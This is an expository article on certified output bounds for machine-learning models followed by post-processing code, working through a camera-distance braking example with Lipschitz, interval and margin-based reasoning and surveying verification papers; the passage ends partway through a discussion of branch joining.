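# Certified output bounds for machine-learning models followed by post-processing: what a component's robustness guarantees for the whole system

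## What is being certified when a model is followed by post-processing?

A certified output bound is a proven limit on how far a machine-learning model's output can move when its input changes by at most a stated amount. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers showed in 2013 and 2014 that input changes too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. Such changes can, for example, make a classifier pick another class, or make the box that an object detector puts around an object shift or collapse (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

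Most of the proofs stop at the network's output. In a working system, ordinary code then sorts the scores, drops weak detections, fits some geometry or computes a braking command. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that models rarely run in isolation. They called it a "relatively unexplored question" whether a robust model makes the larger system behave safely.

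Call the learned model f; taken by itself, it is the component. Call the code after it g, the post-processing. The two together form the pipeline, a single function g(f(x)) that turns the raw input x into the system's output. (The phrase "end-to-end certification" can mean something else: Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, use it for a proof that covers tampering with the training data as well as changes to the test input.)

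### A camera that estimates distance

Suppose a car has a forward-facing camera. The model takes an image and outputs the pixel columns of the left and right edges of the vehicle ahead, say 300 and 340. The code subtracts them to get the vehicle's width in the image, w = 40 pixels, and converts that width into a distance, z = 1440/w = 36 metres. This formula comes from the geometry of a simple camera, in which a vehicle's image gets narrower as the vehicle gets farther away. The constant 1440 is the focal length, 800 pixels, multiplied by the vehicle's actual width, 1.8 metres. If z falls below a set threshold, the code applies the brakes.

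Suppose the model has a certificate that each edge moves by at most 4 pixels for every image within a distance ε of this one. The left edge then stays between 296 and 304, and the right edge between 336 and 344. The certificate bounds the edges in pixels, but the braking code acts on metres, and nobody has yet proved a bound in metres.

### The largest possible change

For the model alone, the quantity of interest is

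D(f; x, ε) = max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars measure the size of a difference. For images a common choice is the largest change in any single pixel value; for the two edges, take the larger of the two movements, so that the certificate above reads D(f; x, ε) ≤ 4. For the pipeline the expression is

D(g∘f; x, ε) = max ‖g(f(x′)) − g(f(x))‖, over the same x′.

(If g has jumps, the maximum may not exist, in which case we use the smallest number that no change exceeds.) Both lines allow the same inputs and differ only in where the change is measured. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a 2026 paper on systems built around language models, frames the pipeline-level question as what still holds at the final output when the raw user input changes by a bounded amount.

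Both definitions compare the new output with the old output, not with the correct one. If the vehicle's real edges lie at 290 and 350, its width is 60 pixels and its distance is 24 metres, but the certificate around 300 and 340 still holds. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. By contrast, *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines an adversarial example for a numerical output as an allowed input whose output lies at least some distance δ from the correct target.

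Computing the maximum exactly is hard. For networks built from ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero), the closely related task of finding the smallest input change that flips a prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that an exact solver could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. In practice, people therefore bound the maximum from above and below.

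An attack searches for an allowed input that changes the output as much as possible. The maximum change is at least as large as the one the attack finds, and could be much larger because the search may have missed a worse input. A certificate is derived by reasoning about all the allowed inputs together, and gives a limit that the maximum cannot exceed. The true maximum lies between these two values, sometimes far from both. In *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the gap between the worst change an attack produced and the proven limit was wide for many of the datasets, but much smaller for one network with six hidden layers, trained on turbine data. We can't tell from a wide gap alone whether the attack was weak or the proven limit was loose.

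The proofs use the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs that the allowed inputs can produce. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so a verifier encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. This over-approximation may include values that no allowed input can produce, but it must include every value that an allowed input can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this rule for the values inside a network.

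A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Checking an enclosure that contains every possible output gives soundness. Enclosures alone do not give completeness, because an enclosure may also contain forbidden outputs that no input produces, and the verifier can then only return "unknown". Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate the range of outputs. SobolBox, a tool described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), estimates the range by searching for extreme outputs. The range it finds lies inside the true one and can miss forbidden outputs, so its verdict that a property holds is, in its developer's words, "high-confidence but unsound".

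### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

At x = 1 the neurons give 1 and 2, so y = −1. Let ε = 1, so x can be anything from 0 to 2.

The simplest method pushes this interval through the network one operation at a time, using rules given by Lorenz and colleagues. A linear step with fixed weights moves the interval's midpoint and multiplies its radius by the weight's absolute value. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, evaluating the two ends is enough. Here 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 3, and ReLU turns that into 0 to 3. The other neuron runs from 1 to 3, and ReLU doesn't change it. The output y then lies between 0 − 3 = −3 and 3 − 1 = 2, so it moves at most 3 from −1.

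That bound is sound but three times too large. Computing y directly gives −x − 1 up to x = 0.5 and x − 2 after it, so y stays between −1.5 and 0 and moves by at most 1. The interval method treats the neurons as if they could vary independently. Its upper end of 2 combines h₁ = 3, which needs x = 2, with h₂ = 1, which needs x = 0. An attack can also miss the true maximum. A search that starts at x = 1 and keeps lowering y will stop at x = 0.5, where y has changed by 0.5, and miss the larger change in the other direction. Together, these two results show only that the maximum change is between 0.5 and 3.

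Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of plain numbers. If the value t entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) gives this rule and similar ones for other operations. For h₁ the rule yields an upper line of 1.5x, and h₂ is exactly x + 1 over the whole range. Subtracting gives y ≤ 0.5x − 1, which never exceeds 0. Choosing α = 0.5 makes the lower line a constant −1.5, so the lower bound is exact; α = 1 would have given −2. The lines are seldom this tight for real networks. When they are too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. This restores completeness if there is time to finish.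 The best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each by a proof or a counterexample.

A Lipschitz bound takes less work to compute but gives less information about any particular input. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so an input change of ε moves the output by at most Lε. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid L. In the small network, the constants are √5 for the first layer, 1 for the ReLUs and √2 for the last layer. Their product is about 3.16, while the true constant is 1. Brau and colleagues call the product easy to compute but typically overly pessimistic, which is why much of the work they survey builds networks whose constant is small by design. Once L is known, the bound holds at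 every input and for every ε, with no further analysis.

### Where the verified function ends

These methods don't require the function to end at the neural network's output. Li and colleagues observe that in control problems the expression to verify is rarely a standalone network. Their tool accepts a computation graph, meaning any function built from a library of basic operations that includes subtraction, division and maximum. The camera's distance formula could be written this way. One could give the tool g(f(x)) up to the value z and state the braking rule as the property to prove, namely that z stays above the threshold for every allowed image.

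*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) is an early example. It bounds how far the sum of two predicted digits can stray from the true sum when a fixed total amount of change is spread over the two images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network predicts settings for a power grid, and a block of sines, cosines and squares then computes how badly those settings violate the physical constraints. The block makes no predictions, but its designers put it inside the verified network because the competition's file format could not express trigonometric functions. The proofs therefore concern constraint violations, which are what an operator would care about.

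In other benchmarks, the certified part of the system ends earlier. The property in the benchmark built on the object detector YOLO concerns the raw output tensor. Another benchmark comes from database indexes in which a first network's prediction selects the second network to run. Verifiers handled that switch poorly or not at all, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace the whole arrangement, and any proof applies to the replacement. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the term open-loop verification for certifying a network apart from the physical system it controls. Anyone reading a certificate has to check which function was verified.

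### Four kinds of guarantee

Certificates for a component also differ in what they promise about its output.

| Guarantee | Claim for every x′ within ε of x | In the camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(x′) = f(x) | The label "vehicle" stays the same |
| Containment | f(x′) lies in a set S | Left edge in 296 to 304, right edge in 336 to 344 |
| Output perturbation bound | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | Each edge moves by at most 4 pixels |
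| Distributional bound | The distribution of f(x′) is close to that of f(x) | The chance of a width under 32 pixels rises from 1% to at most 3% |

The middle two rows describe the same certificate here, since a limit on movement around a known output is also a set. In general they can differ, because the set S can have any shape and need not be centred on the current output. For example, S can be a range that an engineer chose beforehand, as in a problem from the VNN-COMP collection that closely resembles the camera example. In that problem, an image generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. While the requested distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings vary over small ranges, the estimate has to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

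The distributional bound applies to models that involve randomness. It comes mainly from randomized smoothing, which replaces a function with a summary of its outputs under random input noise. Brau and colleagues show that the resulting class probabilities can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Such a bound limits how much more often a bad output can occur, but does not rule one out.

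Some certificates combine more than one kind of guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* assigns each stage of a system a gain and a margin. If the input to a stage changes by less than the margin, the output changes by at most the gain times the change in the input, and any discrete decision the stage makes stays the same.

Invariance is the usual guarantee for classifiers and the most convenient one for a pipeline. If f(x′) equals f(x), then g(f(x′)) equals g(f(x)), even if g is discontinuous, as long as g reads nothing but the certified output. A certificate for a class label normally doesn't cover the confidence score, so a filter that drops detections scoring under 0.5 can still drop one whose label is certified not to change. The certificate also doesn't cover a step that rereads the image, because the image did change.

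Mangal and colleagues remark that for continuous outputs, unlike class labels, the definition of robustness depends on how people use the output. For example, almost any change to the image will shift the two edges slightly, so exact invariance is unattainable. Whether an error of 4 pixels at each edge is small depends on what g does with the edges.

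## How does a bound pass through a continuous post-processing step?

If the model's output moves by at most δ, and the next step in the code has Lipschitz constant L, then the result of that step moves by at most Lδ. The proof takes one line. For every allowed input x′,

‖g(f(x′)) − g(f(x))‖ ≤ L‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lδ.

The first inequality follows from applying the definition of L to the outputs f(x′) and f(x), and the second is the model's certificate. Neither depends on how the model works or which tool certified it, so an engineer can rewrite the post-processing and keep the model's certificate.

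If there are several steps with constants L₁ to Lₖ, the constants multiply, and the final result moves by at most L₁ × … × Lₖ × δ. The product bound for the layers of a network is the same rule applied inside the model.

The camera's first step subtracts the left edge from the right edge. Each edge moves by at most 4 pixels, and the width changes most when they move in opposite directions, to 296 and 344 or to 304 and 336. The width therefore moves by at most 8 pixels and stays between 32 and 48, so the constant for subtraction is 2. (Perhaps the model never moves both edges apart at once, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.)

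### Measuring change the same way on both sides

A Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure change. Subtraction has a constant of 2 when we measure the larger of the two edge movements, which the certificate limits to 4 pixels, and a constant of 1 when we measure their sum. Multiplying the certificate's 4 pixels by the constant 1 would wrongly limit the width change to 4 pixels, when the certificate allows up to 8.

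Switching measures between steps requires a conversion factor. The sum of two movements is at most twice the larger one, so the certificate limits the sum to 8, and multiplying by the constant 1 gives the correct bound of 8 pixels. For a model with a thousand outputs, the factor is a thousand, and the converted bound may be too loose to use.

A bound can also fail to pass from one step to the next because the steps concern different properties of the data. A certificate that covered only the width would be enough for the distance formula, but it would give no bound for a step that used the left edge to work out the vehicle's lane, since both edges can slide across the image without changing the width. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system for bounds on such properties. These bounds don't generally carry over when one step follows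 another, so the system's rule for sequences requires a proof that the property bounded after one step is compatible with the property the next step relies on.

### Three ways to bound the distance

The second step, z = 1440/w, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all positive widths, because the magnitude of its slope, 1440/w², grows without limit as the width approaches zero. The magnitude is 0.9 metres per pixel at a width of 40 pixels and 14.4 metres per pixel at 10 pixels.

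The product rule still holds if L is valid only on the model's reachable outputs, because the proof applies L only to pairs of those outputs. L can also be computed on an over-approximation of the reachable set, since a constant that holds on a larger set also holds on any smaller set inside it. If L comes from a bound on the slope, the larger set should contain the straight line between any two of its points, as an interval or a box does. Otherwise the function could change steeply in a gap that the slope bound doesn't cover.

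For the camera, the over-approximation is the interval from 32 to 48 pixels. Here are three ways to turn it into metres:

| Method | Largest change from 36 m | Range for z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval evaluation | 6 m down, 9 m up | 30 to 45 m | Sound and exact |
| Worst slope on the range, 1.41 m per pixel | 11.25 m either way | 24.75 to 47.25 m | Sound but loose |
| Slope at w = 40, 0.9 m per pixel | 7.2 m either way | 28.8 to 43.2 m | Unsound |

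The exact interval for z is easy to compute here because z always falls as w grows, so its endpoints are 1440/48 = 30 and 1440/32 = 45. A function that rises and falls, or that depends on several outputs, would take more work.

The second method, the product rule, multiplies the 8 pixels by the steepest slope of the curve. The slope is steepest at 32 pixels, where it is 1440/32² ≈ 1.41 metres per pixel, so the result is 11.25 metres. This is loose because the rule applies that slope over the whole 8 pixels in both directions, although the curve is that steep only at 32 pixels.

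Part of the looseness is easy to remove. The Lipschitz constant covers every pair of widths between 32 and 48, but the pipeline's bound only requires comparing each new width with the current one, 40. The largest ratio of output change to width change, measured from 40, is 9/8, or 1.125 metres per pixel. This gives a range of 27 to 45 metres, and the upper end is now exact.

The third method replaces the curve with its tangent at the current width. This is the usual way to estimate how a small error propagates, and it works well for very small errors. For an error of 8 pixels, however, it misses every distance from 43.2 to 45 metres. An engineer who needed the estimate to stay below 44 metres would get a false proof that it does. This is dangerous because overestimating the distance to a vehicle leaves less room to brake.

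A tangent can give a sound bound if we add a limit on how far the curve departs from it. The second derivative of z is at most 0.088 on this range, so the gap is at most ½ × 0.088 × 8², or about 2.8 metres. The curve never falls below its tangent, so we add the gap only to the upper end, and the range becomes 28.8 to 46.0 metres. Code that fits an object's position by linearising the geometry needs the same kind of correction.

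The same certified bound in pixels can allow very different errors in metres. If a vehicle is 18 metres away and appears 80 pixels wide, a change of up to 8 pixels in either direction puts the estimated distance between about 16.4 and 20 metres. If the vehicle is 72 metres away and appears 20 pixels wide, the same change puts the estimate between about 51 and 120 metres.

Bounds can also get looser along a chain of steps. Suppose a tracker turns the distance back into a width, 1440/z, to predict the vehicle's size in the next frame. The two divisions cancel, so the true change is still 8 pixels. But the worst slope of the second division, for distances between 30 and 45 metres, is 1.6 pixels per metre, so the product rule gives a bound of 8 × 1.41 × 1.6 = 18 pixels. This bound is loose because the first division is steepest at a width of 32 pixels and the second at a width of 48, so no single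 input produces both slopes. Interval evaluation returns the exact range, 32 to 48 pixels.

### Code with branches and loops

Post-processing is usually a program with branches and loops rather than a single formula. A branch can turn a tiny change in the input into a jump in the output, so computer scientists long regarded software as inherently discontinuous. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) presented an automatic way to check whether a given program is continuous.

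Continuity alone doesn't give a usable bound. For example, the function eˣ is continuous but can greatly magnify an error when x is large. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) therefore verifies the stronger Lipschitz property, which limits the change in output to a constant times the change in input. The constant may depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on its value.

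Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, brought the two analyses together and used this fragment as a first example:

```
if x > 2:
    x = x / 2
else:
    x = -5*x + 11
```

At x = 2 both branches give 1, so the output doesn't jump when a small change switches the program from one branch to the other. The slopes have sizes ½ and 5, so the whole fragment is 5-Lipschitz. If the last number were 12 instead of 11, the second branch would give 2 at the boundary, and the fragment would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

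Their general rule for branches works the same way. The analysis bounds each branch separately and proves that the branches agree wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. The larger of the two branches' constants then holds for both. An automatic theorem prover can often check that the branches agree.

Chaudhuri and colleagues record each step's constants in a matrix, with one entry for each pair of input and output variables, and multiply the matrices of steps that run in sequence. In the camera's subtraction, the entries for the two edges are both 1, so the bound is again 4 + 4 = 8 pixels.

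A small change in input can change how many times a loop runs. For example, a loop that halves x while x > 1 returns 1 if x starts at 1, but runs once and returns 0.5005 if x starts at 1.001. To rule out such jumps in output, the analysis requires that one more pass changes nothing at any point where a tiny change could decide whether the loop stops. The halving loop fails this requirement because another pass at x = 1 would change x to 0.5.

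If a loop passes the check and runs at most M times, the analysis takes the Mth power of the matrix for one iteration. The result can be too small if the loop stops early. With a constant of 0.5 per iteration, four iterations give about 0.06, but the constant for a run that stops after one iteration is 0.5. The analysis therefore replaces any nonzero entry below 1 with 1.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the system on 13 continuous algorithms, mostly for sorting, shortest paths and spanning trees. It proved 11 of them continuous and found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9 of those. For the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm on a graph with N edges, it proved a constant of N², though the best possible is N. For Floyd–Warshall, another shortest-path algorithm, it proved a valid constant that was exponential in N³, which is too large to be useful.

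The camera's formula falls outside this system because the language has addition and multiplication but no division by a variable, and the analysis searches for constants that hold for all inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention that one could restrict the definition to a region of inputs, as many realistic programs require, but they leave that version out.

### Sensitivity as a type

*Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) puts the constants into a programming language's types. A type normally records what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a list. In this language, it also records how strongly the result may depend on that variable. Reed and Pierce designed the language for differential privacy, which protects individuals in a database by adding noise to the answers. The noise needed is proportional to the constant.

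Reed and Pierce call a function c-sensitive if it magnifies distances by a factor of at most c, which is the Lipschitz condition with constant c. Their main theorem is that if a program is rᵢ-sensitive to its i-th input, and each input moves by sᵢ, the output moves by at most the sum of the products rᵢsᵢ. The type checker finds the constants largely by counting uses. A program that uses x twice is 2-sensitive to it, unless the two uses go into a pair whose distance is defined as the larger of its two components' movements.

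The language has two types of pair, one that measures distance by the sum of the two components' movements and one that uses the larger movement. The type checker keeps them separate, so a programmer can't accidentally combine a bound in one measure with a constant in the other.

Reed and Pierce treat true and false as infinitely far apart, so a comparison such as x > 2 has no finite sensitivity in their system. Neither does a result that depends on the comparison, even when the branches agree at the boundary, as they do in the fragment above.

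One workaround is to build the branch into a basic operation whose constant someone has proved by hand. Reed and Pierce do this with a conditional swap, which puts two numbers in order and is 1-sensitive. The fragment above always returns the larger of x/2 and 11 − 5x, so a programmer could write it with a conditional swap. The type checker would add the constants for the two uses of x, 0.5 and 5, and get 5.5, slightly more than the true constant of 5.

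The language uses recursive functions instead of loops. The type checker assumes that the recursive call has the stated sensitivity, then checks that the whole function does too. Insertion sort built from conditional swaps passes this check with a constant of 1. Any other variable that the function reads from outside gets an infinite constant, because the checker has no bound on the number of calls.

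The type system handles lists and functions that take other functions as inputs, and its checking always finishes. The analysis of Chaudhuri and colleagues handles ordinary branches, but a person sometimes has to supply a fact about a loop.

Neither gives a finite constant for 1440/w over all positive widths, but measuring relative differences does. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) presents NumFuzz, a descendant of Reed and Pierce's language that measures how far apart two numbers are by their relative difference. Measured by ratio, the camera's division has a constant of exactly 1. When the width shrinks by a factor of 1.25, from 40 to 32, the computed distance grows by the same factor, from 36 to 45. But the subtraction before the division then has no finite constant, because small relative errors in two nearly equal edges can cause a huge relative error in the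 width between them.

### Analysing the program and the network together

The methods above start from the model's certificate and then analyze the code. That order fails when the program determines the network's input. For example, a car's speed affects its network's next input, and the network's output then changes the speed.

In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) made an existing program analyser and an existing network analyser exchange results. The program analyser works through the code, keeping an over-approximation of the values each variable can take. When it reaches a call to the network, it passes the set of possible inputs to the network analyser, which returns an over-approximation of the outputs. The program analyser then continues with that result. For a loop, the exchange repeats until the sets stop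 changing.

The method was tested on 26 variants of Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle. The program has about 400 lines of C. It runs for up to 50 steps, and in each step it gets an acceleration from a small network, moves the vehicle and checks for a crash. To make the task harder, the program sometimes sets the acceleration to zero regardless of the network's output.

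On its own, the program analyser has to allow for any output from the network, and it could not prove that the vehicle avoids crashes or reaches the goal. With the exchange and the smallest amount of noise tested, Christakis and colleagues proved both for the vast majority of starting positions. Analysing each position took 12 to 19 minutes on average, depending on the map, and the network analysis took less than a third of that time.

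The handover between the two analysers can lose precision. Suppose the network can return only action 1 or action 7. If the program analyser stores a single interval, it has to cover 1 to 7, which includes five actions the network cannot return. Christakis and colleagues found this too imprecise for Racetrack and switched to a representation that can hold several separate intervals.

Racetrack's property concerns where the vehicle ends up, not the difference between two runs, but the same exchange would work for a perturbation bound. For the camera, one would start with all images within ε of the current one and compute the resulting range of z.

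Later work has concentrated on languages for stating such properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an "embedding gap" between the quantities a program handles, such as distances in metres, and the lists of numbers that a network takes in and puts out. VNN-LIB, the standard format for network verifiers, covers only the network's side of the gap and can refer to only one network at a time. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

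Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let the user write the requirement at a higher level, then translate it for the verifier. Vehicle can also export a proved property of the network to Agda, a tool for checking mathematical proofs, for use in a proof about the larger system. Cordeiro and colleagues still describe language support for such systems as nascent. For networks that control machines, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) developed VerSAILLE, which connects network verifiers to a logic for physical motion so engineers can reuse safety results from control theory.

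### A perturbation budget for a chain of layers

The product rule bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* works in the other direction and computes how large an input change a whole chain can tolerate before its final decision might change.

Each stage is a layer in the paper's terminology, and layer i has gain gᵢ and margin mᵢ. Layer i is certified if a machine-checked proof shows that any input change smaller than mᵢ grows by a factor of at most gᵢ and leaves the layer's decision the same.

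If the first input changes by ε, the change that reaches layer i is at most ε × g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁. This has to stay below mᵢ at every layer. Solving for ε gives the budget for the chain:

B = the smallest value, over all layers i, of mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁).

The divisor for the first layer is 1. The author verified the two-layer case in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and proved the general case by hand, using induction.

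For the camera's post-processing, the formula gives a budget in pixels of edge movement. Subtraction has a gain of 2 and no limit on its margin, while division has a gain of 1.41 and a margin of 8 pixels, the range on which we computed that slope. If the brakes come on below 28 metres and the current distance is 36, the braking step has a margin of 8 metres. The budget is then the smaller of 8/2 = 4 and 8/(2 × 1.41) ≈ 2.8 pixels. The model's certificate allows 4 pixels of movement, which exceeds the 2.8-pixel budget, so the formula fails to certify the braking decision. The decision is nevertheless safe, because exact interval evaluation shows that z never drops below 30 metres. The budget is too small for the same reason that the worst-slope range was too wide.

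A layer that only makes a decision, such as accepting or rejecting a document, has a gain of 0. As long as its decision stays the same, it passes on no change, so later layers don't limit the budget. In the paper's example, a seven-layer system retrieves documents and answers a question. The first layer has a gain of 1 and a margin of 0.12, and the second has a gain of 0 and a margin of 50. The budget is therefore 0.12, and the fourth layer's smaller margin of 0.08 doesn't reduce it.

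Several of the formula's assumptions fail for text, including the assumption that every layer has a certificate. The paper's certificates cover the deterministic code around the language model, but none limits how the model's output changes when a prompt is reworded.

The definition also needs a distance between inputs, and there is no standard one for sentences. The paper uses a finite set of rewordings and measures how far each one moves the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. The budget of 0.12 is a distance between embeddings, so a user can't tell from it how many words can change. The guarantee covers a rewording outside the set only if its embedding also stays within the budget.

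Another problem is that the paper sets the first layer's margin to the largest embedding movement found among the listed rewordings, when it should be the distance the embedding can move before a decision changes. In the seven-layer example, an embedding model that scattered the rewordings more widely would get a larger budget, even though it would be less stable.

The paper's experiments suggest that the stability condition often fails in practice. They used 209 short questions, with 25 rewordings of each, and two embedding models. Between 81% and 85% of the rewordings changed the set of ten documents that the system retrieved. With 64 longer paragraphs instead of questions, the figure was between 63% and 73%. In those cases the retrieval layer's decision changed, so the formula can't guarantee that the final answer stays the same.

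## What happens at thresholds, rankings and other jumps?

The camera's code ends with a test that applies the brakes if the estimated distance z is below a threshold. If the threshold is 25 metres and the output is 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, an estimate of 25.001 metres gives 0 and an estimate of 24.999 gives 1. An input change of 0.002 changes the output by 1, a ratio of 500, and this ratio grows without limit as the two estimates approach the threshold from opposite sides. The test therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the product rule gives no bound for a pipeline that contains it.

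Rounding has the same problem, and so does picking the label with the largest score or the k items with the highest scores. A tiny change near a tie or a rounding boundary can switch the result.

When numbers are sorted, the sorted values move no more than the original numbers do, but the order of the items can change abruptly because two nearly equal items can swap places. Similarly, Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the length of the shortest path through a network changes gradually as the links get longer or shorter, while the path itself can switch to a completely different one. A ranking is therefore harmless if later code uses only the sorted values, but not if it uses which item is in which position.

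### Margin conditions

A step of this kind has a constant output between its jumps. For example, estimates of 30 and 45 metres both produce the command 0. If the certified range doesn't reach a jump, the perturbation doesn't change the value that the step passes to later code.

The condition for this depends on the step. Suppose each value entering the step moves by at most δ:

| Step | What stays the same | Sufficient condition |
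|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The side of the threshold | The value is more than δ from the threshold |
| Largest score | The winning label | The winner leads the runner-up by more than 2δ |
| Top k | The set of k items | The k-th score exceeds the next one by more than 2δ |
| Full ranking | The order of all items | Every gap between neighbouring scores is more than 2δ |
| Rounding to whole numbers | The rounded value | The value is more than δ from the nearest half |

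If each score can change by up to δ, the higher of two scores is guaranteed to stay ahead only when they are more than 2δ apart, because the higher one can fall by δ while the lower one rises by δ. This is twice the margin that a single score needs against a fixed threshold. For example, suppose "car" scores 0.60 and "van" scores 0.50. If each score moves by at most 0.04, "car" stays ahead, with at least 0.56 against at most 0.54. If the certificate only limits each change to 0.08, "car" could fall to 0.52 while "van" rises to 0.58, so "van" could win.

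If we know only the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores, with change measured by the largest single movement, we can certify that the top score stays on top under any input change smaller than its lead divided by 2L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this and shows that L alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because some function with that constant reaches a tie at exactly that distance. If change is measured by Euclidean distance instead, the divisor is √2 × L.

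Bounding the difference between two scores can give a tighter result than bounding each score separately. A brighter image might raise the scores for "car" and "van" by up to 0.08 each but change the gap between them by only 0.03. The lead of 0.10 is then enough. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) computes a Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of scores, and certifies the label if the winner's lead over each rival exceeds ε times the constant for that pair.

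The lead must be strictly larger than the bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier implementation of this method certified any output whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knew the model's weights could search for an input that made every score zero, and the program would certify the result as robust for any ε. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with Dafny, a program verification tool.

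Whether a top-k selection can change depends on the gap between the last item included and the first one left out. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, note that a stable winner doesn't imply a stable top two. With scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.48 and a δ of 0.05, the winner can't change, but the second and third items can swap. With scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30, the same two items stay in the top two, but either can come first.

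Leino and Fredrikson use this second situation to certify more results. Their model looks for any k, up to a chosen limit, for which the top-k set is stable, and abstains if there is none. A user can also specify which labels may share a set. For example, if the braking code treats cars and vans alike, a certificate for the set {car, van} is enough, even if the top label could change from one to the other.

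Rounding has small margins, because no number is more than 0.5 from the nearest half-integer. If δ is 0.5 or more, the condition always fails. Even then, the rounded value can move by at most δ + 1. This is a valid output perturbation bound, but the added constant means it isn't a Lipschitz bound.

A function with jumps can still have a finite Lipschitz constant if its input can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Campion and colleagues describe a malware detector that counts suspicious patterns in a file and reports only the band, such as 0–9 or 10–19. One more pattern can move the count from 9 to 10 and the lower end of the band from 0 to 10. The count can't change by less than 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 10.

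Post-processing often combines several of these steps. For example, non-maximum suppression in an object detector uses both a ranking and a threshold on overlap, so each of its decisions needs a margin.

### Braking at 25 metres and at 32 metres

The camera currently estimates 36 metres, so the system doesn't brake at either threshold. If the system brakes below 25 metres, the decision not to brake is certified, because the exact interval of 30 to 45 metres lies entirely above that threshold.

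The looser range from the worst slope starts at 24.75 metres, a quarter of a metre below the threshold, so it fails to certify the same decision. The slope measured from the current width gave a range of 27 to 45 metres, which lies entirely above the threshold and so does certify it. All three calculations use the same model, certificate and braking code, and differ only in the arithmetic that connects the certificate to the braking code.

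If the car instead brakes below 32 metres, the exact interval contains values on both sides of the threshold, so neither method certifies the decision. A better analysis of the division wouldn't help, because a width of 48 pixels does give 30 metres.

That still doesn't prove that any allowed image would trigger the brakes. The distance falls below 32 metres only when the width exceeds 45 pixels, so the edges have to move apart by more than 5 pixels in total. The certificate allows them to move apart by 8 pixels, but the model may never move them by more than 4. To show that the decision can change, someone would have to find an allowed image that makes the model output a width above 45 pixels.

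Tobler and colleagues measured this grey area for a handwritten-digit classifier. They certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images against input changes of up to 0.3 in Euclidean distance. Attacks changed the label of about 2.5% of the images. The remaining 1.7% were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so some or all of them may be robust.

### When the code could take either branch

If a margin condition fails, the analyser can't determine which branch the post-processing will take. It has three main options: follow both branches and join the results, split the problem into smaller cases, or encode the choice as a binary variable for a solver.

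Joining is the cheapest, but it needs care when the goal is a perturbation bound. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, use this example, where x lies between 1 and 3:

```
if x <= 2:
    y = x + 2
else:
    y = x
```

The first branch gives values from 3 to 4 and the second gives values from 2 to 3. The joined range, 2 to 4, contains every possible y, but joining the branches' error bounds in the same way can miss large errors. Suppose x has a small positive error u. If the true x is exactly 2, the correct y is 4, but the program receives 2 + u, takes the second branch and returns 2 + u, which is off by almost 2. The joined error bound is only u, because the error in y within each branch is u (ignoring rounding).

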